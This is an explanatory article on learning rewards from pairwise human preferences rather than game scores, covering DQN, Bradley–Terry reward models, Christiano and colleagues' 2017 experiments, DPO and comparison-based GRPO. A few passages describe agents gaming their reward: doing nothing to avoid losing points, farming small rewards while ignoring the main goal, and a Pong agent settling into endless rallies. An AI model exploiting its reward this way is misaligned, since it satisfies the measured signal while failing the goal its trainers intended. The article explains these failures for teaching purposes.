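# Learning a reward from pairwise human preferences, and how it differs from learning from a game score

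## What a game score gives a learning agent, and what is missing without one

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward, which is a number. In a video game, the reward can be the game's points. Many tasks that people want machines to do, such as clearing a table or answering a question politely, have no points. For these, researchers often show a person two examples of the agent's behaviour and ask which is better. Two groups independently proposed learning from such answers in 2011 (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The approach is now mostly called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and developers have used it to train language models such as ChatGPT.

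Points and comparisons both push an agent towards better behaviour, but a learning algorithm can do quite different things with each, as a simple game shows.

### The loop, with Pong as the example

Pong is a video game version of table tennis with two paddles and a ball, and the first side to reach 21 points wins. Researchers usually run the Atari 2600 version through the Arcade Learning Environment, software that Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues built around an emulator of the console (*The Arcade Learning Environment*, 2012).

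At each step the agent receives an observation, here a picture 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and picks an action. In Pong, it can move the paddle one way, move it the other way, or leave it alone. The emulator computes what happens next, and the software returns a new picture and a reward. *Faster Deep Q-learning using Neural Episodic Control* (2018) gives the reward as +1 when the opponent misses the ball, −1 when the agent misses it, and 0 the rest of the time. *AtariBench* (2026), which tests models that take in both images and text, still uses this interface. It sends the game an action number and gets back a frame, a reward and a flag for whether the game has ended.

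A single picture doesn't show which way the ball is travelling, so most agents receive the last few frames stacked together. The agent's rule for turning what it sees into an action is its policy. The sum of the rewards over one episode, here one game, is the return. A 21–15 win has a return of 6, and the possible range runs from −21 to 21. During training, most agents count later rewards for less:

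$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a point won a hundred decisions from now is worth about 0.37 of a point won now. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) observe in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that agents generally play better when they train on the discounted sum, even though researchers grade them on the undiscounted sum.

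How does a reward change the policy? One well-known method, the Deep Q-Network or DQN, trains a neural network to estimate q(s, a), the return that should follow from taking action a in situation s. After every step it computes an error:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s', a') - q(s, a)$$

Here s′ is the situation that came next. The method then adjusts the network to shrink the error. When the opponent misses, r is 1, and the estimate for the agent's latest move goes up. In later games the estimate for the move before that one goes up too, because it leads to a situation that now has a high estimate. Over thousands of rallies, the increase spreads back to the stroke that won the point. The method had early success on Pong. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook account, lists Pong among three games at which a 2013 network outplayed an expert human.

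Researchers fix γ before training starts, and the agent estimates the q values. The reward r is the only number on the right-hand side that comes from the game.

### What the points provide

The points come from a rule that somebody had to write. *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014) explains that a programmer has to find where each game keeps its score in the console's memory and identify the conditions that end an episode. The reward at each step is then typically the change in score since the last frame. Once that code exists, nobody has to judge the play, and the same sequence of moves from the same start earns the same points.

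The game score also provides a reward for every frame without anyone having to watch. The emulator can produce up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times the speed of the real console. The standard training run is 200 million frames (Castro, 2025, *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*), or about 38 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second. The emulator alone could produce those frames in a little over nine hours, though the agent's own computation adds to this.

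It matters just as much that the point counter works in every position the agent reaches. Kaufmann and colleagues write that a hand-written reward function can evaluate any combination of situation and action. A learning agent needs this because early in training it blunders into positions that no competent player would reach, and it may end up in long rallies that its programmers never played.

Points can also be added up over time. An agent that loses one point in the first minute and wins two in the second is one point ahead, so it can accept a loss now for a larger gain later.

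Finally, a game score shows how much better one outcome is than another. In Ms. Pac-Man, according to *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), eating a pellet earns a reward of 25 and eating a ghost earns at least 100. An agent choosing between a ghost and three pellets therefore has a reason to go for the ghost.

Atari researchers often discard this last property during training. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, a step known as reward clipping, because one set of training settings will not work across games with very different scores. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) lists highest possible returns ranging from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. This range also shows that a "point" has meaning only within a single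 game. With clipping, the agent cannot distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000. Researchers still use it; for example, *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) trains on clipped rewards and reports the raw scores.

How much clipping loses depends on the game. In Pong it loses nothing. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) remarks that collecting many rewards regardless of their size happens to suit many Atari games, while *First return, then explore* (2020) picks out Pitfall and Skiing as games where the size of a reward indicates how much an event matters. The 2016 work on Ms. Pac-Man's ghosts also tried replacing clipping with adaptive rescaling of the rewards. Its agent did at least as well as the clipped one on 32 of 57 games, with a median gain of 0.4% and a mean gain of 34%. So a typical game hardly changed, a few improved a lot, and 25 got worse. An Atari score contains more information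 than the signal many Atari agents learn from, but even clipped rewards can be summed, and the game supplies them at every step without human labeling.

### The same list for "clip A is better than clip B"

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced the agent's reward with a person's judgments. The person watched two one-to-two-second video clips of the agent's behaviour and picked the better one. They could also call the two equal or decline to compare them. Each answer took three to five seconds on average.

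The contractors in the experiment reached that answer by judgement rather than by a rule, after reading a one- or two-sentence description of the task. Another contractor might choose differently, and so might the same one an hour later.

Each answer also takes a person's time. The 200 million frames of a standard run contain about 50 million decisions, because agents usually act on every fourth frame. A person who spent three seconds on each decision would need nearly five years without a break. Christiano and colleagues therefore asked for feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

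A person's answer covers only the two clips on the screen. If the agent later does something that neither clip contained, nobody has compared that behavior with anything. The person also judges each clip as a whole. At fifteen decisions a second, a clip of one to two seconds contains 15 to 30 decisions, and the answer doesn't identify which of them made the clip better or worse. A point in Pong doesn't identify the winning stroke either, but it does arrive on a particular frame.

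Pairwise comparisons can't be added up like points, because they record which policy did better but not by how much. Suppose one policy plays the first half of a game better than a rival and the second half worse. With points, we can add the two halves to see who won. With only a comparison for each half, we can't tell. The first policy might have been far better early on and slightly worse later, or the reverse, and the comparisons would be the same.

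A preference between two clips gives their order but not the size of the difference. In Ms. Pac-Man, a judge might prefer a clip in which she eats a ghost to one in which she eats a pellet, and prefer the pellet to an empty corridor. Those preferences don't show whether a ghost is worth two pellets or four, which an agent needs to know to choose between a ghost and three pellets. They also don't set a zero point, because a judge can prefer A to B when both clips are brilliant or when both are dreadful.

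Last, the learning rule can't use a person's answer directly. DQN computes its error from a numerical reward, r, for one step of one game, but a comparison only records which of two stretches of play the person preferred, without assigning a number to either.

Comparisons do have some advantages over points. A person's preferences can reflect anything they care about, including things that no programmer thought to count. Christiano and colleagues also chose comparisons over numerical ratings because they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. One reason, according to Kaufmann and colleagues, is that someone rating a single item has no fixed reference to judge it against, whereas two items can be judged against each other. The drawback is that each choice between two options carries at most one bit of information.

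### Order or size, rule or judge

The contrast between a game score and a human preference combines two separate differences, one in the kind of information and one in where it comes from.

A signal is ordinal if it shows only which outcome is better, and cardinal if it also shows by how much, so that differences can be compared and added. In both football and chess, a win beats a draw and a draw beats a loss. That ranking isn't enough to determine whether to accept a certain draw or take a gamble with an even chance of winning or losing, because the better choice depends on the points. Football leagues give three points for a win, one for a draw and none for a loss, so the gamble averages 1.5 points and is the better choice. Chess gives one point for a win, a half for a draw and none for a loss, so the two choices are equal on average.

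The other distinction is whether a rule computes the signal or a judge supplies it. Crossing the two gives four cases:

| | Computed by a rule | Given by a judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Cardinal** | Points in an Atari game | A person's rating, such as 5 out of 7 (meant as cardinal) |
| **Ordinal** | A win or a loss at Go | A person's choice of the better clip |

The result of a game of Go belongs in the lower left because a win by half a point counts the same as a win by fifty. Programmers may record a win as +1 and a loss as −1, but with only two outcomes, these numbers add no information beyond which outcome is better. Any other pair that gives the win the higher number would also rank policies by how often they win. A software test that a program either passes or fails belongs in the same cell.

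The rating in the upper right is meant to be cardinal, but how far people use it that way is a question for experiments. *Learning Rewards*, a set of course slides from Stanford CS 224R, contrasts two questions for a judge, "How good is this trajectory?" and "Which trajectory is better?" A judge can answer the first with a number, and an algorithm can then add and average those numbers. But nothing guarantees that a rater's step from 2 to 3 is as large as their step from 5 to 6, or that a 5 in the morning still means the same thing after two hundred clips.

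Replacing Atari points with a person's comparisons removes information about size and introduces human error at the same time, a diagonal move in the table. If the agent then plays worse, either change could be the cause. To separate them, Christiano and colleagues also ran a simulated judge, a program that could read the hidden game score and always picked the clip that had earned more. Its answers were comparisons without human error, so they belong in the table's lower left cell. Comparing the simulated judge with the human judges, at the same number of answers, isolates the effect of human judgement. The comparison with training on the points themselves isolates the effect of missing sizes less cleanly, because the points also come far more often than the answers.

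### The person gives no number, and the agent gets one anyway

In most methods for learning "without a score", the agent still maximises a number, but a person doesn't supply it. Researchers instead train a reward model, usually a neural network, whose outputs match people's choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues could then use standard reinforcement learning algorithms, with the model's output in place of the game's reward.

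A reward model restores nearly everything on the list. It produces a value for any situation the agent reaches, including the 99% that no person looked at, and it needs no human time per step. Its values can be added up over an episode, the differences between them have meaningful sizes, and a learning rule can use them as r, much as it would use the score in Pong.

A reward model's numbers are estimates, though, whereas a game's rule can't be wrong about points because it defines what counts as one. The model extrapolates from a few hundred or a few thousand human judgements to millions of situations, and it can be wrong in any of them, particularly those unlike the clips people saw. The size of the difference between two rewards also depends partly on the statistical assumptions used to fit the model, since no individual judgement recorded how much better one clip was than the other.

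A deeper assumption is that some single number lies behind a person's choices and can be recovered from them. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, most work in the field assumes this by supposing that each judge has a utility function which can serve as a reward. A smaller body of work does not. Some methods also skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy directly from the comparisons, an approach revived in training language models. Reinforcement learning as a whole also relies on the "reward hypothesis", the idea that all goals are well described as maximising reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this hypothesis among three habits of thought that the field should relax.

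### Points are a choice too

A game score depends on human choices, so in general it shouldn't be treated as the truth and human comparisons as an imperfect copy of it. That treatment is reasonable in an experiment where the score is the target. Game designers picked the point values to make a cartridge fun to play, and The Arcade Learning Environment then specified how to convert them into rewards. Researchers make further choices every time they train an agent.

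Some of these choices produce odd results. Bellemare and colleagues found that in Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, the highest-scoring of their simple agents did nothing and so lost no points. Machado and colleagues note that in some games an agent can raise its score by repeatedly collecting small rewards while ignoring what a human player would regard as the main goal.

In many Atari games the player has several lives, and researchers can choose whether an episode ends when the agent loses one or only when the game is over. If it ends at the first lost life, dying cuts off all future reward, so the agent has a stronger reason to avoid it. Castro reports that, by default, two popular software packages end episodes only when the game is over and two others end them at a lost life, and that the setting can make a large difference to how well agents do. Researchers also choose the discount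 factor, γ. Castro points out that if they train the same algorithm with two values of γ, it isn't clear which of the resulting policies is better.

A sound score can also reward something other than what the trainer wants. The score in the racing game Enduro would train an agent to pass other cars, but Christiano and colleagues wanted one that drove level with them. They came close with about 1,300 comparisons. The agent stayed almost exactly alongside moving cars for a substantial part of each episode, though changes of scenery confused it.

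Outside old arcade games, there is often no score. Newer consoles had moved away from games built around points, according to the 2014 comparison of Atari algorithms. According to the Stanford slides, people working in robotics, dialogue and driving often use a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the real aim. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings. That function seems hard to write, but most people could look at two plates of eggs and say which they would rather eat.

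## How a set of comparisons is turned into a training signal

### Scores from inconsistent choices

A person who compares the same two items many times may not always choose the same one. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone used this inconsistency as a basis for measurement. He supposed that each item makes an impression whose strength varies around a fixed average, and that people choose whichever item makes the stronger impression at the time. The closer two items' averages are, the more often this variation reverses their order, and the more evenly the choices split. The split is therefore evidence of the distance between the averages, without anyone having to state it.

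Thurstone described the variation with the bell-shaped normal curve. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a version with a simpler formula, which the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already studied in the 1920s for tournament results. In the Bradley–Terry model every item i has a hidden score, s_i, and the chance that a person prefers i to j is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}} = \sigma(s_i-s_j)$$

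Here ≻ means "preferred to", and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88% and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Elo ratings in chess use the same curve in different units, with a gap of 1 equal to about 174 rating points.

Researchers mostly use the formula in reverse, to infer scores from choices. Suppose people prefer A to B 80% of the time. The odds are 4 to 1, so the gap between the two scores is ln 4, or about 1.39. Suppose they also prefer B to C 80% of the time. The gaps add, so A scores 2.77 above C, which gives odds of 16 to 1. The model therefore predicts that people will prefer A to C 94% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. Thurstone's normal curve gives 95%, so the shape of the curve makes little difference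 here. The assumption that every item can be placed on a single scale matters much more, and people's choices sometimes violate it.

### Fitting a reward model

Training a neural network to score thousands of video clips means reducing a measure of how badly its scores fit people's choices between clips. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. The loss is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one.

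In the Bradley–Terry model each item has one score, but a reinforcement learning agent needs a reward at every step. Christiano and colleagues connected the two by taking a clip's score to be the sum of the rewards that the network predicts for its steps:

$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t) - \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)\Big)$$

Here o is what the agent observed at a step, a is the action it took, and r̂ is the network's predicted reward. The superscripts mark the clip. For each pair, the loss is

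$$-\mu_1 \ln \hat P(1 \succ 2) - \mu_2 \ln \hat P(2 \succ 1)$$

If the person picks the first clip, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If they call the clips equal, μ₁ and μ₂ are both ½. If they say they can't compare them, the pair is left out of the data.

Suppose the network predicts a total reward of 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is 73%. If they do, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If they prefer the second, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. If they call it a tie, the loss is the average of the two, 0.81, and predicting equal totals would reduce it to 0.69.

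Training then changes the network's weights to lower the loss. The size of the push on the gap equals the probability that the network had given to the other answer. In the example, an answer that agrees with the prediction widens the gap with a push of 0.27, and an answer that contradicts it narrows the gap with a push of 0.73. Because the total is a plain sum, each of the 25 steps in an Atari clip receives the same push, so it takes many answers to identify which moments matter. The ball passing the opponent's paddle appears mostly in clips that people preferred, while the ball drifting across the middle of the screen appears in preferred and rejected clips alike. To fit all the answers, the network has to assign the reward to the frames where the ball passes the paddle.

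Christiano and colleagues also assumed that 10% of answers are random, reasoning that people make some mistakes however obvious the right choice is. This changes the predicted chance from P to 0.9P + 0.05, which lowers the 73% in the example to 71%. The adjustment matters more when the gap is large. With a gap of 10, the plain formula gives the less likely answer a chance of about 1 in 22,000, so a contractor who presses the wrong key adds 10 to the loss. With the adjustment, every answer has a chance of at least 5%, so none can add more than 3.

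Reward models for language models use the same loss, but they usually produce one score for a whole response. As Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into a score. They then train it on the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. Most use the data only once, because further passes lead to overfitting, in which the network memorises particular answers and predicts new ones less well.

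### What the answers leave undetermined

Since the loss depends only on differences, adding 100 to every clip's total leaves the loss unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. Rewards for language models are even less constrained, because people compare two responses to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. A reward model could add 5 to the score of every answer about cooking and subtract 5 from every answer about tax, and it would predict every comparison equally well. Its scores can rank two recipes written for the same prompt, but the comparisons don't show that a recipe with a score of 3 is better than tax advice with a score of 2.

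Comparisons don't always determine the scale of the reward. When people pick A over B 80% of the time, the loss is lowest when A's predicted reward is 1.39 higher than B's. But if a judge picks A every time, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.31 per answer at a gap of 1 to 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10, so no finite gap fits best. The gap the network learns then depends on when training stops and how heavily the researchers penalise large weights. Assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time doesn't help, because the predicted chance of picking A still rises towards 95% as the gap widens.

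In this model, the information about the size of rewards comes from people's inconsistency, so a perfectly consistent judge provides less of it. The simulated judge, which read the game score and always picked the clip with more points, was perfectly consistent. Consistent answers can still limit the ratios between rewards, because clips contain different mixtures of events. If a judge always prefers a clip with one ghost to a clip with three pellets, a ghost must be worth more than three pellets, but this would still hold if every reward were multiplied by ten.

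An arbitrary zero and scale are harmless for most purposes. An agent that maximises its return behaves the same way if every return doubles or rises by 7. But the zero point matters when rewards arrive at every step and the agent's behaviour affects the number of steps.

Consider a maze in which the exit is 20 steps away and gives a reward of 1, a pit is 5 steps away and gives nothing, and reaching either one ends the episode. If the agent does neither, the episode runs for 100 steps. With no other rewards and no discounting, the best policy is to walk to the exit. If all the clips are the same length, adding a constant to the reward at every step raises both totals in every comparison by the same amount, so the comparisons can't reveal the constant. But its effect on the agent is large:

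| Added to every step | Exit | Pit | Wander for 100 steps | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Exit |
| +0.1 | 3 | 0.5 | 10 | Wander |
| −0.1 | −1 | −0.5 | −10 | Pit |

All three reward functions predict the same answers from people, and they train three different policies.

Christiano and colleagues avoided this by removing or hiding early endings. In the robotics tasks, they let an episode continue after the robot fell over and added a penalty to the task's true reward instead. In Atari, they withheld the signals that a life or a game had ended. They said that endings would reveal information about the task that was supposed to come only from people. The change also means that any constant in the learned reward is added equally often, whatever the agent does. A reward model that gives each response a single score avoids the problem for a similar reason, because the constant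 is added once per response, regardless of length.

### The agent acts, people compare, the model is refitted

A reward model fitted only once, on clips of an untrained agent, would have to score play that wasn't in its training data as soon as the agent improved. Christiano and colleagues therefore ran three processes in parallel throughout training.

In the first process, the agent plays, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the sum of the predicted rewards. The reward for the same move can change during training because the reward model keeps changing. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" therefore uses policy-gradient methods, which directly raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and cope fairly well with a shifting reward.

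The second process cuts pairs of clips from the agent's recent play and sends them to a person. It favours pairs whose predicted answer is most uncertain. Each answer goes into a database with the two clips. The third process trains the reward model on the answers collected so far, using the loss described above, and passes the updated model back to the first process.

The Atari runs began with 500 comparisons of clips from a randomly initialised policy, and the reward model trained on these before the agent started learning. Otherwise the agent might have learned a bad policy from an untrained reward model and been unable to escape it later. The rate of comparisons then fell during training, roughly halving each time the number of steps doubled. When the researchers instead collected every comparison at the start, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to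 win any, which led to endless rallies.

Their reward model was an ensemble of three separate networks whose outputs were averaged. Each network trained on its own random sample of the database, the same size as the database but drawn with replacement, so some answers appeared more than once and others not at all. The networks tend to agree where many answers constrain the reward and can differ where there are few, and the second process used these differences to find uncertain pairs. The researchers put each network's outputs on a common scale before averaging, because the comparisons don't determine the scale. Otherwise, a network whose outputs were ten times larger would dominate the average.

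For each network they also held back a fraction 1/e of the answers (about 37%, roughly the share that sampling with replacement leaves out anyway) to check for overfitting. They penalised large weights and adjusted the penalty to keep the loss on the held-out answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training answers. A ratio above 1.5 suggests that the network is memorising the training answers, and a stronger penalty lowers the ratio. A ratio close to 1 suggests that the penalty is too strong for the network to learn some of the patterns it otherwise could.

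Finally, the researchers shifted and rescaled the combined reward to have a mean of zero and a fixed standard deviation, which was 0.05 for Atari. These values did not come from people's comparisons, but they let the researchers reuse learning rates and other settings from agents trained on ordinary game scores.

### Direct preference optimisation

Language model developers can skip the separate reward model. The method that made this popular, direct preference optimisation or DPO, comes from a piece of algebra by Rafailov and colleagues. It starts from the usual goal of RLHF for a language model, which is to find a policy π that maximises

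$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] \; - \; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here x is the prompt, y is a response, and π_ref is the reference policy, normally the language model before this stage of training. The second expectation is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy has moved from the reference. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. Without the penalty, the policy could drift to unusual responses on which the reward model is unreliable, or produce only a few high-scoring responses.

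Lambert sets out the solution step by step. Dividing by β and changing the sign turns the problem into minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}\right]$$

The denominator is the reference probability of a response, scaled up if its reward is high. These scaled values don't add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each of them by their sum over all possible responses fixes that. Call the sum Z(x). The expression is now the divergence between π and a proper probability distribution, minus log Z(x), which doesn't depend on π. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore

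$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

This formula is hard to use directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every response that the model could possibly write. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The unknown sum now sits in a term of its own, which depends on the prompt and not on the response. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to one prompt. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so subtracting one from the other removes it. With y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one, the loss for a comparison is

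$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

A small example shows the cancellation. Suppose three responses are possible, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and let β be 1. Then Z is 4.71, and the best policy gives the responses probabilities of 0.784, 0.173 and 0.042. The logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the reference probability is 0.45 for the first response and −0.55 for the second. Each value is lower than the true reward by log Z, which is 1.55. The two values still differ by 1, as the rewards do, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only this difference.

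The loss is the same one used to fit a reward model, but with β times a log-ratio in place of the predicted reward. Training on it adjusts the language model itself, raising the probability of preferred responses and lowering that of rejected ones. As before, comparisons that the current model gets wrong have a larger effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the language model to degenerate.

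With β at 0.1, a 73% preference corresponds to a difference of 10 between the two log-ratios, which means the policy has shifted the odds between the two responses by a factor of about 22,000. Small changes per token can produce a shift this large because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each response has 200 tokens, raising each token's probability by about 2.5% in one and lowering it by about as much in the other is enough.

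DPO inherits the scale problem from the Bradley–Terry model. If a pair appears only once in the data, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the policy moves the two probabilities further apart. Lambert describes two variants that address the resulting overfitting. Conservative DPO assumes that some percentage of the labels are wrong. If it assumes 10%, the loss is lowest when the policy implies a 90% preference, which is a gap of about 2.2. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) drops the logistic assumption, and its loss is also lowest at a finite gap.

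Another weakness is that the loss depends on how the two probabilities compare, not on whether either rises. If the preferred response becomes half as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the loss falls. The lost probability goes to other responses, possibly ones that nobody compared. According to Lambert, both probabilities often fall in practice, though the exact effect on the finished model isn't well understood.

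In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning on a learned reward, in tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert cites several later comparisons that put DPO and its relatives "a hair behind" reinforcement learning. One likely reason is that basic DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, often written by other models, while a reward model can score new responses from the model being trained. Developers still use DPO widely because it is simple to run, and Lambert considers the choice of data more important than the choice of algorithm. The preference comparisons used for training now often come from an AI judge. For Olmo 3, an open language model, the developers paired preferred responses from a 32-billion-parameter model with rejected responses from a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

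### Win rates within a group

A separate reward model is also unnecessary if the policy produces several attempts at the same task and a judge compares them. Developers already train language models on groups of responses with group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The policy generates several responses to a prompt, each response gets a numerical reward, and training raises the probability of those with rewards above the group's average. The size of the change depends on the response's advantage. *Range-GRPO* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which the advantage is the response's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

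*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) studies an advantage that needs no rewards. Each attempt scores +1 for every other attempt in the group that it beats, −1 for every one that it loses to and 0 for every tie, and its advantage is the average of these scores. With four attempts and no ties, the best one wins all three of its comparisons and gets 1. The second wins two and loses one, so it gets 1/3. The third gets −1/3 and the last gets −1. The table compares this advantage with the standard formula for two groups that differ only in their best outcome.

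| Advantage computed from | Outcomes worth 10, 9, 2, 1 | Outcomes worth 100, 9, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores (standard GRPO) | 1.12, 0.87, −0.87, −1.12 | 1.73, −0.46, −0.62, −0.65 |
| Comparisons | 1, 1/3, −1/3, −1 | 1, 1/3, −1/3, −1 |

When training uses scores, raising the best outcome from 10 to 100 makes it discourage the outcome worth 9, which it previously encouraged. The same change has no effect when training uses comparisons. Yu proves that advantages computed from comparisons stay the same under any transformation that preserves the order of the outcomes. Standard GRPO advantages stay the same only if the transformation adds a constant, multiplies by a positive constant, or does both.

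This method computes advantages by counting each attempt's wins and losses against the others in its group, without fitting a Bradley–Terry model or inferring hidden scores. The steps from 1 to 1/3 and from 1/3 to −1/3 are equal because each is one place in the ranking, whatever the difference in quality. An attempt's advantage also depends on which other attempts are in its group. The outcome worth 9 would get an advantage of 1 if the others were worth 3, 2 and 1.

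Yu shows that such an update, on average, raises the policy's win rate against a frozen copy of itself. The improved policy replaces that copy after each update. The average win rate within a group stays at one half however much the policy improves. In a group of four, for example, the shares of comparisons won are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which average one half. To see progress, researchers therefore need an outside opponent, such as the model as it was before training. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) analyse within-group win rates in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, as part of a broader theory of rewards that depend on the rest of the group. They find that GRPO trains strongly on these win rates even though no change to the policy can alter the group's total.

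If each action always leads to the same outcome, beating the current policy more often means getting better outcomes, and Yu shows that a policy is stable only when it picks the best ones. When outcomes are random, an action can win most comparisons and still have a worse average. In Yu's example, one action always earns 0, and another earns 1 nine times in ten and loses 20 the rest of the time. The second action averages −1.1, but it wins 90% of comparisons with the first, so the update favours it. Training on the scores themselves doesn't automatically prevent this. Standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, chose the worse action in all 20 of Yu's test runs, and only the version without that division chose the better one.

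If a judge gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time, however clear the case, the expected update shrinks by half. A judge who sometimes picks whichever item came first does less damage, because these errors cancel on average and only make the updates noisier, as long as the order of presentation is unrelated to the actions. Mistakes confined to near-ties also do little harm, since comparisons with a clear winner keep almost their full weight.

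For tasks with many steps, a single advantage for a whole attempt is a coarse signal. Yu's version starts several attempts from the same situation and, at certain points, compares what happens from there on among the attempts still running. By then the attempts may be in very different positions, and one that had already gone well might win because of its earlier moves. To correct for this, Yu uses the same comparisons and the Bradley–Terry loss to train a second network that predicts the winner from the positions alone. The advantage is the actual result minus the predicted one, with a win scored as 1 and a loss as −1. If the positions gave an attempt an 80% chance of winning, the predicted result is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so a win gives an advantage of 0.4 and a loss gives −1.6. The second network learns hidden scores much as a reward model does, but they are used only for the baseline, and the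 actual result still comes from the judge.

Each update uses new responses, so it needs new comparisons, whereas a reward model can keep scoring after people stop answering. Comparing every pair takes 6 comparisons for a group of four responses, 28 for eight and 120 for sixteen. Eight responses to each of 1,000 prompts would therefore require 28,000 comparisons. At four seconds per comparison, about the contractors' pace with short clips, one person would need about 31 hours, and comparing two long responses takes far longer than four seconds. In practice, the judge is usually another language model. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), which trains models to write long texts, includes a baseline of this kind, which compares every pair of responses to the same query and gives GRPO each response's win rate as its reward.

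Some schemes save computation by comparing fewer pairs. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes one from an earlier project, Writing-Zero, that picks one response in the group at random and compares all the others with it. A group of 16 then needs 15 comparisons instead of 120. But if the judge names only a winner, much of the ranking is lost. For example, if the reference response is the third best of four, the best and second best both beat it and receive the same reward.

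## What an ordering of outcomes cannot reveal

The gaps between Bradley–Terry scores measure strength of preference only if people make mistakes the way the model's curve describes. Without that assumption, comparisons give only an order, which is a problem when an agent has to trade one outcome against another, take a risk or serve several people.

### Strength of preference

Suppose a developer is choosing between two versions of a chatbot. Version A fixes a dangerous medical error in the answer to one prompt. Version B still makes the error but answers two other prompts in a slightly better style. People who compare the answers prompt by prompt will prefer A once and B twice, so B wins the count. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives the medical fix a value of 100 and each improvement in style a value of 0.2. By those values A is far better, but the comparisons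 count each improvement as one win.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm given only comparisons between answers to the same prompt can always pick the best available model. In their proof, two people both prefer the first model's answer to prompt 1 and the second model's answer to prompt 2, so they give identical labels. One of them cares more about prompt 1 and so wants the first model, while the other cares more about prompt 2 and wants the second. The algorithm receives the same data in both cases and returns the same model, which is wrong for one of them. Extra labels don't help, because the two people would agree on those as well. The two people stand for two possible sets of preferences for a single developer, so the problem doesn't come from disagreement among judges.

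How often people choose one response over another measures how reliably they can tell which is better, which is different from how much the difference matters. Bradley–Terry, the usual method for recovering the sizes of preferences, relies on these frequencies. Nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with it, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice, so the model gives both improvements about the same value. Whitfill and Slocum add that most datasets contain only one comparison of any two responses, so there is no frequency to observe. A neural network can partly get around that by pooling similar pairs, but it would still value correcting the spelling about as much as correcting the dangerous advice.

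Training makes these trade-offs whether or not anyone has specified them. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples through a DPO run, the average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

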